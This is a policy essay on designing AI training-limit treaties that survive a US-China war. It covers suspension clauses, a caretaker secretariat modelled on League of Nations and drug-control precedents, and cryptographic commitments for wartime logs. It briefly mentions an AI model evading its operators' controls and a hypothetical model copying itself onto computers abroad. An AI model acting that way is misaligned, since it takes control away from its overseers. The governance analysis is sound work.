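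But stopping the clock would have required both sides to recognise the suspension. The United States held that Russia's suspension had no legal effect, so it would also have denied that the clock had stopped. The rule therefore has to be triggered by a notice, and the treaty itself has to define what makes that notice valid.

New START also shows why the trigger matters. Russia was at war with Ukraine, not with the United States. Under the 1922 or 1936 wording, it could have lawfully suspended the whole treaty if it judged that the war affected its defence. A trigger limited to fighting between the parties would have given it no such right. Russia might well have suspended the treaty anyway, but it would have faced worse consequences, because other governments could have treated the suspension as a plain violation.

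### Whether escape clauses help states to return

Political scientists use the term "escape clause" for a rule that lets a state temporarily set aside its obligations. They disagree about whether such clauses strengthen agreements.

The main theoretical case for such a clause comes from trade. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that repeatedly set trade barriers and sometimes face unpredictable surges of political pressure at home. An escape clause lets a government under pressure raise its barriers for a while, accept a penalty that both sides agreed in advance, and then return to the agreement. Without the clause, a government under enough pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. The model predicts that an agreement with an escape clause will be easier for governments to sign and will last longer.

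The result depends on the size of the penalty for using the clause. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement is worth little. If it is too large, they ignore the clause and cheat. In the model, the institution confirms that the escaping government has borne the penalty but does not force it to do so.

By that standard, the London clause was far too easy to invoke. Britain had to send only a one-sentence note, and the neutral United States only a telegram and an enquiry. Still, the model fits war badly. A domestic steel industry may put pressure on one government while the other faces none, but a war between two parties gives both a reason to escape on the same day. Each also has less reason to care about future cooperation with a country it is trying to defeat.

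In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) coded a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She argued that states choose flexible terms to suit the problems they face, and that they tend to prefer a fixed term when they are unsure how an agreement will work out. This suggests that expiry dates are often deliberate. Governments uncertain about AI may refuse to sign an agreement with no end date, so a dormancy clause should preserve a fixed term. Her sample covers how states design treaties, so it cannot show whether a state that suspends one later returns to it.

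*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes the trade-off that worries the critics. A generous exit clause encourages states to join and to accept deeper commitments, but it also makes leaving easier when compliance becomes inconvenient. Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, so exit is a regular part of treaty practice. Most were permanent, which makes them weak evidence about temporary escape.

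A closer comparison is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets a government temporarily suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them when the suspension ends. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, stay in force throughout.

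Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (*Emergency and Escape*, 2011) compared derogations with states of emergency around the world from 1976 to 2007. They found that stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely to derogate formally. They argue that these governments answer to voters and judges, and use derogations to assure both that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A government that doesn't fear courts or elections has less reason to file a notice.

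That finding should worry anyone drafting an agreement between the United States and China. An American president might follow the clause partly because Congress and the courts were watching. The Chinese government would face much less domestic pressure, so its incentive to follow the clause would have to come from other states.

A formal derogation does not guarantee that the suspended rights will return. France derogated from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended its state of emergency two years later. But Israel has derogated from the covenant's rules on detention ever since it ratified the covenant in 1991. The covenant lets each government decide when to file the notice ending its derogation, and sets no date on which the suspended rights return by default.

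Neither side of the dispute has much evidence about reciprocal limits between enemies, but theory and the historical record both support giving an escape clause a penalty for using it and an end date. The London treaty had neither. I would not infer from its failure that a stricter clause would have worked, but these omissions are easy to correct.

### A model clause

The following clause assumes an agreement with the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP on any training run, several members besides the United States and China, a fixed term, and a neutral depositary such as Switzerland. Schedule A would list the obligations a belligerent may suspend: inspections, the exchange of chip registers, joint approval of mid-sized training runs, the limits on research, and the training cap.

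1. When the armed forces of two or more parties have fought each other for seven days, each of those parties may suspend obligations in Schedule A.
2. Every party shall continue to keep records of its chips and training runs, and shall not exceed 10^25 FLOP in any training run.
3. A suspension begins when the depositary receives a notice that names each obligation and gives a reason for suspending it. Any obligation that the notice does not name stays in force.
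4. Parties that are not fighting shall continue to perform all their obligations. They may relax an obligation among themselves only by unanimous agreement.
5. The term of this agreement, and the notice period of any withdrawal, stop running when the first suspension begins and start again when the last one ends.
6. Hostilities end on the date of an armistice or, without one, after thirty days in which the parties' forces have not fought each other. The depositary shall publish that date. Every suspended obligation resumes ninety days after it, unless all the parties that were fighting notify the depositary of the same later date.
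7. The Executive Council shall meet in the depositary's capital thirty days after hostilities end, without further invitation.

Line 1 relies on an event that outsiders can observe rather than on a government's opinion. Arming another country's enemy does not count as that event, and neither does a single exchange of fire.

Line 2 follows the Washington treaty in protecting a small core. Many governments at war would break an unconditional cap of 10^24 FLOP and then have a reason to hide what they had built. A wartime ceiling ten times higher leaves room for military systems while keeping the largest runs unlawful. The figure is illustrative, and technical staff would need to revise it in peacetime as algorithms improved. Nobody could verify the ceiling during the war. New START's limits survived about three and a half years without inspections, but its parties were not fighting each other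 and could count missile silos from space.

The notice in line 3 is part of the burden of suspending the agreement. A belligerent can no longer suspend everything with a single blanket statement, and it has to justify each suspended item to governments whose trade or neutrality it may need. The burden is modest, and it is heaviest for a government that cares about its reputation.

Line 4 is a response to Hull's telegram of 2 October 1939. A neutral government would object, with some justification, that it has to stay under a cap while the belligerents exceed theirs. The neutrals can jointly relax the cap among themselves, but none of them can use another country's suspension as an excuse to stop complying. The line would have no effect in a treaty with only two parties, which is a reason to bring in other members early.

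Line 5 keeps the fixed term that cautious governments want, but time spent at war does not count toward it. It also delays any withdrawal until after the war, as the mine ban treaty does. A government should find that delay easier to accept here than in the mine ban treaty, because it can lawfully pause the obligations it cannot perform.

Line 6 combines features of the two naval treaties. The obligations return by default, as in 1922, but only after an interval, which the drafters of 1936 had good reason to want. The interval is ninety days, the longest gap that the MIRI draft allows between updates of a chip register, so each party should have time to prepare a new one. Every former belligerent must agree to postpone the date. World Trade Organization dispute rulings follow a similar rule, taking effect unless all members, including the winner, vote to reject them.

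The first meeting, under line 7, comes sixty days before the obligations resume. The parties can use the interval to lower a cap that wartime research has made too high. The depositary should not be a likely belligerent. Britain was the depositary of the London treaty and also the first party to suspend it.

### The clause in an invented war

Suppose the agreement enters into force on 1 January 2029 with the five-year term that Finke recommends. On 3 March 2032, during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, American and Chinese ships begin firing at each other, and the fighting continues. On 12 March Washington notifies Switzerland that it is suspending inspections and the exchange of chip registers, because Chinese forces could use both to choose targets. Two days later Beijing suspends the same obligations and also the cap, saying it needs a larger model to direct drones. Washington then suspends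 the cap as well. Brazil and Britain, which are not fighting, stay under the cap and continue to admit inspectors.

The original term would have ended on 31 December 2033, during the war. Because the term stopped running on 12 March 2032, the agreement still has a year and nine months left when the two governments sign an armistice on 20 June 2034. The council meets in Bern on 20 July. The suspended obligations resume on 18 September, and the agreement now expires in July 2036.

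At the Bern meeting, China declares a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The run was lawful, so China loses little by admitting it. The United States secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which broke the wartime ceiling, so it has a strong incentive to hide the run. The clause gives states less reason to conceal lawful runs, but they still have reason to conceal the most dangerous models.

A government could abuse the clause at several points. One that wanted to be rid of inspectors might keep a minor naval clash going for a week to trigger the suspension. Seven days of combat between nuclear powers is a large risk to take for that, but a leader who already expected a war might take it. A longer threshold would make this harder, but it would also leave enemy inspectors inside data centres for longer during a real war.

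The notices could also become misleading. Suspending the cap would reveal to the enemy that a large training run is coming, so a government might leave the cap off its list and secretly exceed it. Or both sides might list every obligation in Schedule A on the first day and give the same stock reason for each, which would make line 3 a formality, as it was in 1939.

If the two sides stopped fighting without an armistice, one of them could keep the agreement suspended by firing a missile every four weeks, so that thirty days never passed without an attack. The drafters could let the depositary, the Swiss government, disregard isolated attacks. But it could then declare a war over while one side insisted that it was still fighting, and both Washington and Beijing would be reluctant to grant it that power.

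A government could also let the ninety days pass and then refuse the inspectors visas. No clause can prevent this, but line 6 would make the refusal a breach from the first day, and the other parties could respond to it as one. Under the London treaty, the same government could have kept consulting about a date for years without breaking any rule.

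## Keeping a secretariat alive during a war

The model clause requires the council to meet thirty days after the fighting ends, which depends on the agreement still having a staff to prepare the meeting. Under the MIRI draft, that staff might be gone by then, because a council divided by the war could neither fund it nor replace its director-general.

Before a war starts, a caretaker secretariat needs authority to act without the belligerents' consent, money that does not depend on their yearly contributions, a headquarters they cannot easily seize, staff willing to stay, and a governing body that can still meet during the war. The League of Nations, the main international organisation between the world wars, had prepared some of these by 1939.

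### The League of Nations after 1939

In 1938 the Assembly of the League of Nations, in which every member had a vote, gave its administrative and financial powers to the Secretary-General and the Supervisory Commission, a small committee that oversaw the budget. In 1939 it also gave them the powers of the Council, the smaller body on which the great powers sat. The historian Mumby explains that this allowed the Secretariat, the League's permanent staff, to function in a crisis that came months later. *The Wartime Experience of the League of Nations, 1939-47* (Edwards, 2013) reports that in December 1939 the Assembly also extended the terms of the experts on its technical committees until the League's political bodies could meet again.

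The delegation of powers let the League adopt a lawful budget even though the Assembly did not meet again until April 1946. A British minister told the House of Commons that the Supervisory Commission had met in July 1941 and approved the 1942 budget under its emergency powers (Hansard, 1941).

The League's preparations for money and staff were much weaker. After Germany invaded western Europe in May 1940, the budget dropped drastically and more than 80% of the Secretariat's officials left, some willingly and others because they had no choice. Gram-Skjoldager, another historian of the League, estimates that about one hundred staff remained.

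In September 1939 the League and the International Labour Organization (ILO), its partly independent sister body, let their officials choose between leaving with full benefits and staying on. About a quarter stayed. Kim and Gray (2025), in *The Determinants of 'International Men'*, used pension and compensation records to compare the two groups. Officials who had once worked for their home governments were much more likely to leave. Long-serving officials were more likely to stay at the ILO, but Kim and Gray did not find the same effect at the League. An AI agreement would probably borrow many of its inspectors from national laboratories and ministries. Those inspectors would be the first to go home, so the caretaker's core staff should be career employees.

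The delegated powers also made it more dangerous to have the wrong person in charge. In the summer of 1940, Joseph Avenol, the French Secretary-General, tried to bring the League closer to Nazi Germany and Vichy France. Gram-Skjoldager describes this as an attempt to turn it into a pro-Axis body. Princeton University offered the League a refuge in June, but Avenol refused it, according to Mayer's *The ILO during World War II*. His plans failed and he resigned in August, but if he had stayed, no Assembly could have met to replace him.

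His Irish deputy, Seán Lester, took over. Two of Lester's first acts were to propose a budget for 1941 and to move much of the staff out of Geneva, which Axis or Axis-friendly forces now surrounded on three sides. Mumby considers both acts crucial to the Secretariat's survival. The Treasury went to London, part of the economic section to Princeton, and the drug-control offices to Washington. Lester stayed in Geneva. Health work continued there and in Singapore, but Japan captured Singapore less than five months after the British minister had listed it among the League's working offices.

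The Princeton group did best. Edwards reports that the economic section had 65 staff in Geneva in 1938 and its Princeton mission had grown to just under 40 by the summer of 1945. A $50,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation paid for large studies of the Depression and of economic policy between the wars. When the League's economic and financial committees met in 1942, they split one session between London and Princeton so that as many members as possible could attend.

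Moving to the United States also changed the work. The American government refused to give the League's missions official status and wanted the economists to be "very discreet". Edwards nonetheless finds that the League's technical work became more political than ever before, because the officials tied it to the Allies' aims for the peace. They had good reasons to prefer the Allies to Hitler. But an AI caretaker that took sides in this way would be useless to the other party, and the caretaker exists so that this party can return to the agreement.

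### The labour office in Montreal

The ILO brings together governments, employers and trade unions to set labour standards. In February 1939 its governing body set up a committee to plan for an emergency, according to Mayer's summary of a thesis by the historian Victor-Yves Ghebali. The organisation then abolished 44 permanent posts, suspended the contracts of officials called up for military service, and cut spending by 15%. These steps reduced its staff from 498 to 316 while it was still in Geneva.

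The International Labour Organization's (ILO's) first choice of refuge shows that an evacuation plan can become useless. The ILO took a one-year lease on a hotel in Vichy, a French spa town with plenty of rooms and a good telephone network, where it could send 50 officials if Germany invaded Switzerland. In June 1940 Marshal Pétain's government moved to Vichy for the same reasons, and the ILO's American director, John Winant, had to find another base. London was under threat, an island in the Azores was too small and remote, and the US Senate would probably have refused legal immunity to staff from belligerent countries. Winant settled on Montreal.

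In August 1940 he told the member governments about the move, although he had been unable to get the chair of the workers' group to agree. The Swiss did not want to lose the organisation, so he argued that the move was a temporary transfer of essential staff and that the office itself remained in Geneva, where he left a few people to handle liaison and archives. Forty officials of 18 nationalities formed the core of the new centre. The Vichy government forbade French officials to go to a belligerent country, so they stopped in the United States. Canada did not settle the staff's privileges and immunities until August 1941, a year after the decision to move.

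The ILO then recovered. Its staff grew from 70 in 1941 to 143 in 1944. Members paid their dues directly to the ILO in Montreal instead of through the League, and 52 of the 57 states that had belonged in 1939 were still members in 1944. The organisation stopped adopting new labour standards but kept monitoring the old ones, using a shorter reporting form that about 60% of countries returned. This is a sensible model for an AI agreement, because a neutral government with a small civil service might fill in a two-page report on its chips during a war but put off a fifty-page one.

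The ILO gave up its neutrality by operating from Canada, which had been at war with Germany since September 1939. About three-quarters of its income came from the British Commonwealth, the United States, India and China. Germany, Italy and Japan had already left the organisation, so it had few relationships with the Axis powers to lose. Edwards notes that too many members were absent from the ILO's October 1941 conference in New York for it to count as a formal session or adopt conventions. The conference endorsed parts of the Atlantic Charter, the British and American statement of war aims, and held its closing session at the White House.

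Choosing a side helped the ILO survive because the Allies won and wanted to keep it. The ILO could do useful work with only the Allies, but the caretaker secretariat of an agreement to limit AI training could not take sides, because the agreement needs both the United States and China, whichever wins.

### Drug control with both sides

The League of Nations' drug-control bodies are the closest precedent for a caretaker secretariat for an AI agreement. They ran a system of limits, reports and accounts for a dangerous product, and they kept part of it working in countries on both sides of the war.

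The League built its drug control system in response to large-scale diversion from licensed factories. From 1925 to 1929, at least a hundred tonnes of their morphine, heroin and cocaine passed into the illegal trade, according to Renborg (1964), a former League drug official. A 1925 convention required exporters and importers to obtain government permits and created the Permanent Central Opium Board to monitor the drug trade. The Board's members were independent experts rather than government representatives, so a war between two governments did not automatically divide it.

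A second convention, in 1931, added limits on manufacture. The system ran on a yearly cycle:

1. Each government estimated how much of each drug its doctors and scientists would need in the coming year. A new committee, the Drug Supervisory Body, examined the estimates and published them for every country and territory in the world.
2. During the year, governments sent the Board quarterly figures on imports and exports. A government whose needs changed could file a supplementary estimate and explain it.
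3. After the year ended, the Board compared each country's figures for manufacture and trade with its estimates.

UNODC's *Estimated world requirements of narcotic drugs in 1964* (1964) explains that the Board used the estimates to calculate limits on manufacture and imports for each country and drug. If the quarterly returns showed that exporters had shipped or authorised more of a drug than a country's import limit allowed, the Board had to notify the parties to the convention, and they could authorise no more exports to that country for the rest of the year. The League's Assembly said in 1934 that the Board had already imposed this embargo several times.

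If a government sent no estimate on time, the Supervisory Body wrote one for it, even if the country had never joined the convention. Exporting countries that had joined then had to respect that figure, so a government could not avoid the system by staying silent.

After the war began, the Opium Board and the Supervisory Body opened offices in Washington. Renborg, who headed the League's drug section, also moved. LONSEA's *LoN Social Questions and Opium Traffic Section*, a staff database, lists him in Washington from December 1940, in London from November 1943 and back in Geneva from May 1945. He later wrote that the Secretariat had maintained drug control with both sides and with neutral countries. By January 1943, every country the League's officials counted as free, except Liberia, had sent its estimates for the year. Files at UN Archives Geneva show that the Supervisory Body was still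 working in 1945 on the world's drug requirements for 1946.

Renborg was defending his own record, but the Board's figures partly support him. The United Nations' *Limitation of Production of Raw Materials* (1947) reproduces the Board's tables for 1937 to 1946. For every year of the war, they include figures on morphine manufacture from Finland, which fought alongside Germany, and from occupied Belgium and Norway. They also include figures from Hungary, another German ally, up to 1943. The Board compiled the tables in 1947, so some of these returns may have arrived after the fighting ended.

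The gaps in the record are at least as important. Three of the world's largest morphine producers are missing manufacturing figures: Germany and the Soviet Union for every wartime year, and Japan for the years between 1939 and 1945. The League had expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland, which may explain why the Soviet figures are missing. The UN's *Report of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs* (1946) lists seventeen countries in Europe and five in Asia that had not submitted annual reports for some or all of the years from 1939 to 1945.

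Even so, the Board could learn something about Germany from its suppliers. Neutral Turkey, a major opium producer, reported shipping about 33 tonnes of raw opium to Germany in 1942 and 49 tonnes in 1943. Germany had used about 40 tonnes to make morphine in 1938, so the Turkish figures suggest that German morphine production had not collapsed. They could not show what Germany did with the opium or how much it got elsewhere.

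In 1943 Switzerland, a neutral country, told the Board that war conditions prevented it from supplying statistics on drug production. The British Legation in Bern (1943) protested in a note of 7 May, pointing out that most countries were still complying at least in part and that only Switzerland had officially declined. Britain wanted the figures partly because they would make it easier to restore controls in Europe later. Switzerland seems to have supplied them in the end, since the Board's tables include Swiss figures for 1942 and 1944. Still, the episode shows that a neutral host will not necessarily be the most cooperative member.

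Governments could also send false returns, which could be worse than sending none. In 1946 the American delegate told the UN commission that occupation authorities in Japan had found two sets of official production records. The Japanese government had kept the true figures for itself and sent the Board a false set that grossly understated its output, especially of heroin. The United States had been accusing Japan of drug violations since 1937, but the Board had no way to inspect Japanese factories.

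The system also should not get credit for everything that improved. The New York Times' *Narcotics Traffic Is Curbed by War* (1942) reported that the illegal trade had shrunk, but the League itself attributed the decline to the war, which had cut or restricted international communications.

Many governments kept reporting because every belligerent needed morphine for its wounded. Renborg adds that national drug officials had run their controls for years and mostly carried on with them. Filing a return added little to that work. An AI agreement could likewise build its chip register on records that governments keep for their own purposes, such as export licences and electricity permits for data centres. But neither Washington nor Beijing would need anything from the caretaker as urgently as the belligerents needed morphine.

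Washington also gained influence by hosting the drug bodies and became their most powerful member, although the bodies had stayed in touch with both sides. American Foreign Relations' *Narcotics Policy* describes how American officials used the move to strengthen their hold on international drug control, and by 1945 they were nearly setting the agenda of the new UN commission.

### Capture, rivals and lost trust

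Three other wartime institutions show how a caretaker can survive in name and still fail.

Germany was able to take control of the International Criminal Police Commission, the forerunner of Interpol, because it was based in Vienna. European police chiefs had founded the Commission there in 1923, and in 1934 its members agreed to let the head of the Vienna police serve as its president. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Nazis chose the head of the Vienna police and therefore the Commission's president. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi security police, took over the presidency in 1940, and the headquarters moved to Berlin with its files on international criminals. Police officials from several countries had to re-establish the organisation in Brussels in 1946.

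An AI agreement could make the same mistake less obviously. If its rules made the head of the American or Chinese AI institute the caretaker's director, the government that appointed the institute's head would also control the caretaker's director. Keeping the only copy of the chip register on servers in either country would be nearly as bad.

If a caretaker secretariat does too little, someone else may take over its work. In 1940 the Universal Postal Union and the International Telecommunication Union, which set the rules for mail and telephone traffic between countries, stopped their official activities, and only their small offices in Bern kept working. German and Italian engineers still needed common standards for equipment. In November 1940 they proposed an informal working group, but Hitler ordered a formal organisation instead, partly for propaganda (Henrich-Franke and Laborie 2018,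 *European Union for and by Communication Networks*).

Fourteen postal and telecommunication administrations founded the European Postal and Telecommunication Union in Vienna in October 1942. Its permanent office opened there in April 1943 and took over tasks from Bern, such as compiling a table of European rates. Its committees met in Copenhagen and Vienna that year. Swedish and Swiss experts stayed in contact with it, though neither country joined. The German advance had made the union possible. Because of the German retreat, the office cancelled a meeting planned for October 1944, and the union did no more work.

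Henrich-Franke and Laborie stress that the rival body's engineers mostly continued the older unions' work, using familiar procedures, and that several of them returned to international cooperation after 1945. The rival body may therefore have done some good. It threatened the older unions because it met a need they had stopped meeting. The same need would arise with AI, because developers and governments would still want agreed ways to measure the computation in a training run. If the caretaker stopped updating its methods, the existing network of AI institutes could write new ones without China, and China could write its own. After the war, inspectors from the two sides might disagree about whether a given run had broken the cap.

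The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, a bank for central banks, had a secure neutral seat and its own income, but it lost the Allies' trust through transactions it considered proper. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, it carried out an instruction to move Czechoslovak gold to the German central bank's account. During the war it accepted interest payments from Germany in gold, some of which investigators later traced to the central banks of occupied countries. The Allied conference at Bretton Woods in July 1944 recommended closing the Bank as soon as possible. It survived because European central banks still found it useful after the war.

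The caretaker could receive an instruction like the Czechoslovak one. If Chinese forces occupied part of Taiwan, Beijing might ask it to move the data centres there to China's entry in the chip register. The caretaker would appear to recognise a conquest if it accepted the change and to take Taiwan's side if it refused. To avoid this choice, the agreement should freeze the register's ownership column on the day the war begins and have the caretaker record later claims separately, without ruling on them.

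### What makes international organisations last

These cases might be unusual, so it helps to look at larger samples. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tracked intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third have died. Outside shocks, including wars, are a leading cause. Organisations are more likely to die from such shocks if they are new, have few members or lack a central structure. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found that international organisations with larger secretariats tend to live longer.

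The MIRI draft would start out weak on at least two of these counts. The agreement would be new, and its Executive Council would at first have only two members, who are also the most likely to fight each other. Drafters can address the second weakness by bringing in other members from the start. The agreement would at least have a central technical staff.

The finding about staff size is harder to act on, because governments give large secretariats to organisations they already value, and may keep those organisations alive for the same reason. Hiring another hundred people would not make Washington and Beijing want the agreement. A larger staff might still help by giving the organisation more people who can find new work and funding, as the economists did at Princeton. In the statistics, an organisation also counts as alive if it merely exists. The League survived the war by that measure,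 although the Allies had decided well before the fighting ended to replace it and hand its remaining work to the United Nations.

### A caretaker for an AI agreement

The sketch below fits the model clause, with Switzerland as depositary and several members besides the United States and China. All costs are rough assumptions in 2026 dollars.

Authority would pass to an emergency commission of five people from countries outside the war. Member states would name them in peacetime, with substitutes in case one of their countries joined the fighting. The commission would take over when the depositary received the first notice of suspension, or when the Executive Council had failed to meet for sixty days. It could approve the caretaker's budget, move its seat, and appoint or dismiss its director. The power to dismiss is included because of Avenol. The commission could not change any limit on AI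 training, which makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept a body on which neither sits. Three commissioners would be enough for a decision, and they could vote remotely.

The caretaker would have 40 staff, the number that formed the core of the ILO's centre in Montreal:

- ten to look after the chip register and the other records
- twelve analysts to estimate what the belligerents are building
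- eight inspectors to keep working in countries outside the war and train others
- four lawyers and liaison officers to deal with both sides
- six people for security and administration

The secretariat's staff would all be permanent employees, and no more than a few should be American or Chinese. A few would be useful because they would know whom to call at home, but their governments could order them back or put pressure on their families.

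The main office would be in Bern, with a second site in a country far from the likely fighting. Singapore would be convenient for Asia in peacetime but a poor choice for a war over Taiwan. The League of Nations had a health bureau there when Japan captured the city in 1942. Uruguay would be safer. Both hosts should sign immunity agreements before any war, so that the staff do not spend a year without immunity, as the ILO's did. A few people should work at the second site from the beginning, because a leased but empty building can prove unusable when war comes, as the ILO's reserve site in Vichy did after France fell in 1940.

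| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 40 staff at $250,000 each, including pensions and allowances | $10 million |
| Satellite images, trade data and outside analysts | $4 million |
| Two offices, secure storage and communications | $3 million |
| Testing AI models that developers release publicly | $2 million |
| Emergency commission, travel and legal advice | $1 million |
| Total | $20 million |

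A reserve of $120 million would cover five years of this, with $20 million left to recruit and train inspectors as the war ended. If the war lasted longer, halving the staff would save $5 million a year and make the other $100 million last more than six and a half years. The United States and China could each pay $45 million when the agreement came into force, and the other members could pay the remaining $30 million. The reserve would cost about as much as 3,840 of Nvidia's H100 chips did in 2025, a small fraction of what a large AI company spends on a data centre.

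Payment in advance matters more than the exact amount. The ILO's wartime income came mostly from one side, and a caretaker secretariat for an AI agreement that had to ask Washington for money each year would soon lose Beijing's trust. The reserve also has to be out of the warring governments' reach. If the secretariat held it all in dollars at American banks, the US government could quickly freeze it, so it should be held in several currencies and in at least two countries outside the war.

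The caretaker would have no access to the belligerents' data centres, so its most valuable job would be to publish an estimate for each state that stopped reporting, as the Supervisory Body did. It would start from the last chip register, add known deliveries and subtract likely losses from age and bombing. Suppose the register showed that China had the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips when the war began. If suppliers in neutral countries reported selling it the equivalent of another 200,000, and satellite images suggested attacks had destroyed data centres holding 400,000, the caretaker would publish an estimate of 4.8 million, with a wide margin for chips China had made itself. It should publish only national totals, not the locations of surviving sites.

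The agreement could attach consequences to the estimate. Under the 1931 convention, exporters had to stop supplying a country that reached its ceiling, even if that country had not agreed to one. Members outside the war could similarly promise to stop selling AI chips and chip-making machines to a belligerent that passed a set total. This would probably be the hardest part of the plan to negotiate, because neutral governments might lose a profitable trade and the rule would favor belligerents that made their own chips over those that relied on imports.

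Opium was also easier to track than computing power. Factories used it up making morphine, so countries had to keep buying or growing more, and customs officers could count many of the purchases at the border. A chip works for years without needing to be replaced. A better training algorithm can make every existing chip more useful without crossing a border or changing the totals in the caretaker's estimate.

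The caretaker could therefore track algorithmic progress by testing the models that companies still released to the public and measuring how much computation they needed to reach a given level of ability. It would use the results to draft a revised training cap each year. If efficiency was improving threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years to be as strict as before. The council would then have a draft cap to discuss at its first postwar meeting, though the draft would be too high if a belligerent had kept its best methods secret.

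The caretaker secretariat's liaison officers could also carry warnings that neither belligerent could easily send alone. If an American laboratory lost control of a model that began copying itself onto computers abroad, Washington might want to warn Beijing without opening a diplomatic negotiation or revealing where the laboratory was. The officers could pass on a short technical warning in a format that both governments had agreed on before the war. Beijing might suspect a trick, so the staff would need the technical skill to check whatever parts of the warning they could from outside the laboratory.

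None of this would let the caretaker detect a secret training run in an existing data centre. It could not tell whether either side had stayed under the wartime ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, and it should not certify that they had. The Opium Board printed the figures Japan sent it. If the caretaker did the same with a belligerent's declarations, it should clearly mark them as unverified.

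## Keeping records and checking afterwards what happened during the war

A caretaker secretariat has no way to watch a belligerent's data centres, so inspectors who return after the war will depend heavily on records from before it. They would need at least these:

- the last baseline of chips and data centres, with serial numbers and the power supply of each building
- every declaration of a training run, with the amount of computation it used
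- the tests that inspectors used to measure what a model could do, including the questions, software and scoring rules
- reports of incidents, such as a model that got around its operators' controls

The tests are easy to overlook. If inspectors test a model in 2034 with different questions from those they used in 2032, they cannot tell whether a higher score means the model is more capable or the test is easier. The incident reports would help them decide which laboratories to visit first.

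The secretariat also has to keep staff who can interpret the records. For example, someone who doesn't know that two buildings with different names share a power line may misread an entry in a chip register.

### What the League saved and lost

The League of Nations had a large library in Geneva, full of documents that governments had sent to promote cooperation. Rasmussen, one of its librarians, explains in *The League of Nations Library During the War* (1944) that military intelligence services would have found much of this material useful. When war broke out, the library cancelled every reader's card and made people apply again. It also told its staff to consider possible misuse before answering questions from outsiders.

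In May 1940, when a German invasion of Switzerland seemed possible, the library's staff fell from 24 to five. Several governments then stopped sending publications, probably in part because the enemy might capture them on the way. The library asked governments outside Europe to store copies until it could collect them. Rasmussen expected some governments to forget, especially those that printed few copies or had no central office for publications.

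A second collection made up for some of these gaps. Rasmussen went to the United States in January 1941 to build a library for the League's economists at Princeton. The Geneva library sent lists of what it was no longer receiving, and Princeton acquired what it could. Geneva spent its own small budget mainly on material that would be hard to find after the war. A caretaker secretariat could likewise start by copying whatever is likely to disappear, such as a chip supplier's sales records.

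Princeton's library had only two staff, who could not catalogue everything, and Rasmussen admitted that it relied more than usual on what they remembered. Relying on memory is risky when records may have to outlast a long war, so the AI secretariat should write a guide to its files while the people who compiled them still work there.

The League also lost records unnecessarily. In 1940, the papers that Eric Drummond, its first Secretary-General, had left in Geneva were destroyed for fear of a German invasion. According to Gram-Skjoldager, a few of his files survive because he had taken them with him and later returned them.

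An AI agreement could avoid that choice by requiring encrypted copies in at least three countries, such as Switzerland, Uruguay and a third state far from the fighting. Staff in Bern could then destroy their copy if an army approached, without losing the record. The secretariat could split the decryption key among the five members of its emergency commission so that rebuilding it would take any three of them. This would prevent one corrupt member from leaking the files, while still letting the commission open them if it lost two members.

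The agreement also needs rules on who may open which records. Sealing the secretariat's files would keep detailed material, such as floor plans, inspectors' notes and incident reports, from the enemy. It would not hide the sites in the chip register, because each belligerent would already have the other's last register. The secretariat's analysts could use the register during the war, but only three commissioners acting together could open the rest. When the fighting stopped, both sides would receive the full file on the same day, so that neither could accuse the other of editing it first.

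### How a government can commit to a secret log

The belligerents will hold the records of the war years, and each will have had plenty of time to change them. A government can make such changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic commitment when it creates a record. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the record but later lets others verify that nobody has altered it.

The code comes from a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a record of any length into a short number. A toy version works on a pocket calculator:

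1. In March, a government's log shows one training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The government picks a secret random number, 7316, and writes the 4 after it to make 73164.
2. It squares 73164 and divides the result by 9,973. The remainder is 3,038, and it publishes that number.
3. After the war, it gives inspectors the log and the random number. They repeat the calculation and also get 3,038.
4. If the government had changed the 4 to a 2, the inspectors would have started from 73162 and got 9,576. They would know that the log was not the original.

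The random number keeps the log secret. Without it, an enemy could try every figure from 1 to 9 and see which one produced the published code.

The toy function is too weak for real use. A dishonest government could claim that its random number was 4651 and that the log contained 2, because 46512 also gives 3,038. There are fewer than 10,000 possible codes, so a computer can find such matches at once. Modern hash functions commonly produce codes of 256 bits, or binary digits. In a 2019 proposal for nuclear agreements, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten estimate that finding two records with the same 256-bit code would take about 2^128 attempts. At a trillion trillion attempts a second, that would take roughly eleven million years.

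Two additions make the method suitable for a long war. At the start of each month, the depositary could publish a new random number, which each government would have to include in that month's log. The government must then have prepared its code between seeing that number and publishing the code. Philippe and colleagues also suggest that each new commitment should include the previous one, with the government's digital signature. To rewrite its March log, a government would then have to change every later code as well, and the other parties would already have copies of those codes.

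Hash functions can fail. Researchers found two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older standard, though cryptographers had expected this for years. Philippe and colleagues would combine several functions so that the result stays secure as long as at least one of them does. This would also reduce distrust, since each side could contribute a function it chose. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a "passport" for individual warheads that combines American and Russian functions in this way. The United States and China could pair an American function with SM3, the Chinese national standard. The danger is greater for an AI agreement than for a nuclear one, because the models that the belligerents train during the war might help break the functions that protect the logs.

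### What matching codes leave open

If the United States had left its secret training run out of its monthly logs during the invented war over Taiwan, every code would still match when it opened the logs in 2034. The matching codes would prove that nobody had edited the logs since 2032, but not that the logs were complete or true. Japan's false opium figures would have passed the same test if Japan had committed to them in this way.

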